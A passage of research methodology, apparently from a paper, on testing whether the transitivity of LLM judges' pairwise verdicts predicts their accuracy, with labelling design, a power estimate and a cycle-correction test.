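To find out whether consistency predicts accuracy, researchers need independent quality labels on all three pairs in each triad. RewardBench 2 cannot supply these labels for its rejected responses. Several people who haven't seen the verdicts being tested should label each pair. Researchers should not derive the labels from separate scores for each response, because that would force the labels to be transitive.

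Many annotators and judge models would then compare every pair at least twice, without the option of a tie. A wrong answer is more likely to come from bias if the judge repeats it each time, and from random error if the judge's answers vary. Researchers could use these results to estimate both b and e for each judge.

Researchers testing this should measure cycles on one set of prompts and accuracy on another. When the correct order is transitive, one or two of the three judgments in a cyclic triad are wrong, so accuracy within the triad is 67% or 33%. Measuring both on the same triads would therefore build in some correlation between consistency and accuracy. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 across judges with 80% power would take about 29 judges, whereas the RewardBench 2 correlation is based on four sets of instructions.

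The same labels could test correction directly. Researchers would count how many of the deleted answers are wrong, and compare the accuracy of the remaining answers with the accuracy after deleting the same number at random. They would have to analyse separately any triad whose quality labels form a cycle too strong to be chance, because breaking such a cycle removes a correct answer.
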